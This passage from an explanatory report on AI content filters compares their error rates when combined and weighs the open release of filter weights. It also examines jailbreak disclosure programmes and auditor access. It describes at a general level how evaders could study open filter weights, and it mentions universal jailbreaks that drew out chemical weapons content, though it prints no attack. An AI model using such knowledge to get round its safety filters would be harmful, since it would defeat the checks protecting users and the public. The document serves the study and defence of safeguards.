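An operator can also use several filters, so that one may catch harmful content that another misses. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. On the benchmarks in *HaloGuard 1.0*, the smaller of its two models wrongly blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. If two filters had these error rates and their mistakes were independent, blocking every prompt that either one flagged would miss about 0.9% of harmful prompts but wrongly block about 8.4% of harmless ones. Blocking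 only the prompts that both flagged would wrongly block about 0.2% of harmless prompts but miss about 18.1% of harmful ones.

| Rule | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Block if either filter objects | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Block only if both object | 18.1% | 0.2% |

Blocking a prompt when either of two filters flags it makes evasion much harder but nearly doubles the number of honest users refused. In practice, the improvement in protection would be smaller, because filters trained on similar data share some of their mistakes. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a separate classifier worked well because their mistakes tended to differ.

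Combining filters also takes more computation. LLaDA-Guard, for example, scores each text three times under each of two assumptions, so it does six calculations where a conventional filter does one. Screening the traffic first, as Anthropic does, avoids much of this computation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a similar arrangement where small classifiers choose what a slower filter, Safety Reasoner, will examine. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs while the user continues, and OpenAI intervenes if the filter finds something unsafe. This shortens the wait for honest users, but some harmful text may appear before the check finishes.

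A combination of filters is harder for an auditor to understand than a single filter, because a refusal doesn't show which filter caused it or whether the chatbot itself declined. If the auditor finds that a service refuses too many questions about medicines, for example, the operator still has to work out which part to repair. Operators could remove most of this difficulty by recording each filter's decision separately and sharing those records with auditors.

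### Releasing or withholding the weights

An operator reveals the most by publishing the filter's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then run the filter on their own computer, see every score and send unlimited queries without being monitored. Many filter developers have done this. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with downloadable filters from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and others. The table gives each filter's average F1 on six collections of safe and unsafe text, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that it let through.

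| Filter | Average F1 | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.85 | 88% |
| WildGuard | 0.85 | 77% |
| NemoGuard | 0.83 | 80% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 0.83 | 80% |
| Granite Guardian (5 billion) | 0.82 | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 95% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.76 | 93% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.75 | 90% |

Most of the filters with a high F1 score blocked a fifth or more of the harmless prompts. An operator choosing among them can see this trade-off only because outsiders could test the filters.

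Open weights also let readers check published results. *HaloGuard 1.0* and Lek and colleagues both report F1 scores for the ToxicChat conversations. They agree closely on Qwen3Guard (0.69), WildGuard (0.71) and Llama Guard 4 (0.51), but for the largest ShieldGemma model, one reports 0.73 and the other 0.30. A difference in the threshold or the instructions given to the filter could explain this, and anyone can download the model to test it.

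HaloGuard is a useful test of openness because its developer, Astroware AI, presents it as the first open-weight filter based on the method behind Constitutional Classifiers. For each harmful subcategory, its training data include harmless requests on the same subject with similar vocabulary. The smaller model, with only 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.91 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.87 for the best rival. These are the developer's own results, and the report gives two different false positive rates for the larger model, 3.5% and 4.7%. Because the weights are open, outsiders can measure the rate themselves, which they can't do for Anthropic's filters.

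The risk is that an evader gets the same advantages and the developer can't take them back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. The paper is about powerful general models, but the point also applies to filters. When someone found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could add a new classifier for every user at once. The developer of a downloadable filter can publish a corrected version, but some operators will keep using the old one.

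An operator can publish a filter's weights without revealing everything about its decision boundary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models judge content against the operator's written policy, so two operators with the same weights and different policies have different boundaries. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each category, which an operator could keep private. With either measure, a copy will not always give the same answer as the deployed system, though the filter's general weaknesses are still exposed.

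OpenAI also kept a stronger filter, Safety Reasoner, for itself. On an internal test that required a correct answer under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, compared with 46.3% for the larger public model. On OpenAI's older public moderation dataset, the two scored about the same. Outside developers get a useful filter, and an evader who studies it learns about a related system instead of the one OpenAI runs, though the two may share some errors. The arrangement is less useful to auditors, who can't learn how the private model treats its users by measuring the public one.

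### Reporting a weakness

Outsiders will find errors in a filter however much its operator reveals, and the operator needs to hear about them before evaders use them. Software companies have long invited people to report security flaws privately. The companies fix the flaws and then let the finder publish. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, in which they argued for adapting this practice to AI safeguards.

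Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the agencies' case. Public reporting programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage researchers to disclose problems responsibly. They could include bug bounties, which pay people for finding weaknesses. But sorting the reports can take a lot of work, so a developer should first have sound basic security and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about. The programme also needs a clear scope, and reports that staff can track and reproduce. The agencies caution that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

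They left open how to judge the severity of a weakness when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. Nearly a year later, neither problem had a general solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers needed permission to disclose even weaknesses the company had already fixed. It was unclear whether a researcher could warn a second company about a jailbreak that also affected its model.

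Other large developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence of serious chemical weapons content, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, since a written record could help someone prove negligence. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but the programmes' published rules support much of their complaint.

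Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with the company, but reporters aren't paid. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5, which suggests to Barton-Cooper and Gleave that outside pressure made more difference than the severity of the risk.

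One proposal is to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the company running the filter has fixed the problem or had a reasonable time to do so. This fits the dual-use argument well, because the public learns that a filter failed and how quickly the company responded, without evaders getting a working attack.

For weaknesses that affect several companies, they want an independent clearing house to grade each report, notify every affected developer and coordinate publication. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

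### Vetted access and legal duties

A reporting programme handles errors that someone has already found. To measure a filter properly, an auditor needs more access than the public gets, but companies can refuse it, as several developers of skin-cancer classifiers did. An alternative is vetted access, in which an operator checks who the auditor is and agrees on terms before revealing more.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each kind of security risk, using a framework they developed from interviews and three workshops with 39 experts in all. They rate ordinary access to a model's outputs "high" for jailbreaks, even though it reveals nothing about the model's internals. They rate safety test results "medium" for jailbreaks, because the results show where the defences are weak. An operator therefore has to protect an auditor's findings as well as its own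 scores.

The recommended controls include vetting auditors, recording their sessions, and agreeing beforehand on how to disclose a dangerous discovery. The recommendations also include legal protection for good-faith research, which matters because testing a filter can violate a company's terms of use. Each condition has a drawback for the auditor. Security checks and secure computers favour large organisations over individual researchers, and an auditor who depends on the company's permission may hesitate to criticise it. The ratings are the judgement of the experts consulted, and Google supported the project. The project considered only closed models, so it gives no guidance on downloadable filters.

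Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate.

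Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient. A company could argue that labels and a few thousand queries are enough, while an auditor trying to measure a rare error would need scores and far more queries. The duties apply to the model's provider, so a business that adds its own filter to someone else's model may fall outside them. They cover testing by experts but don't settle what an ordinary user should learn after a refusal.
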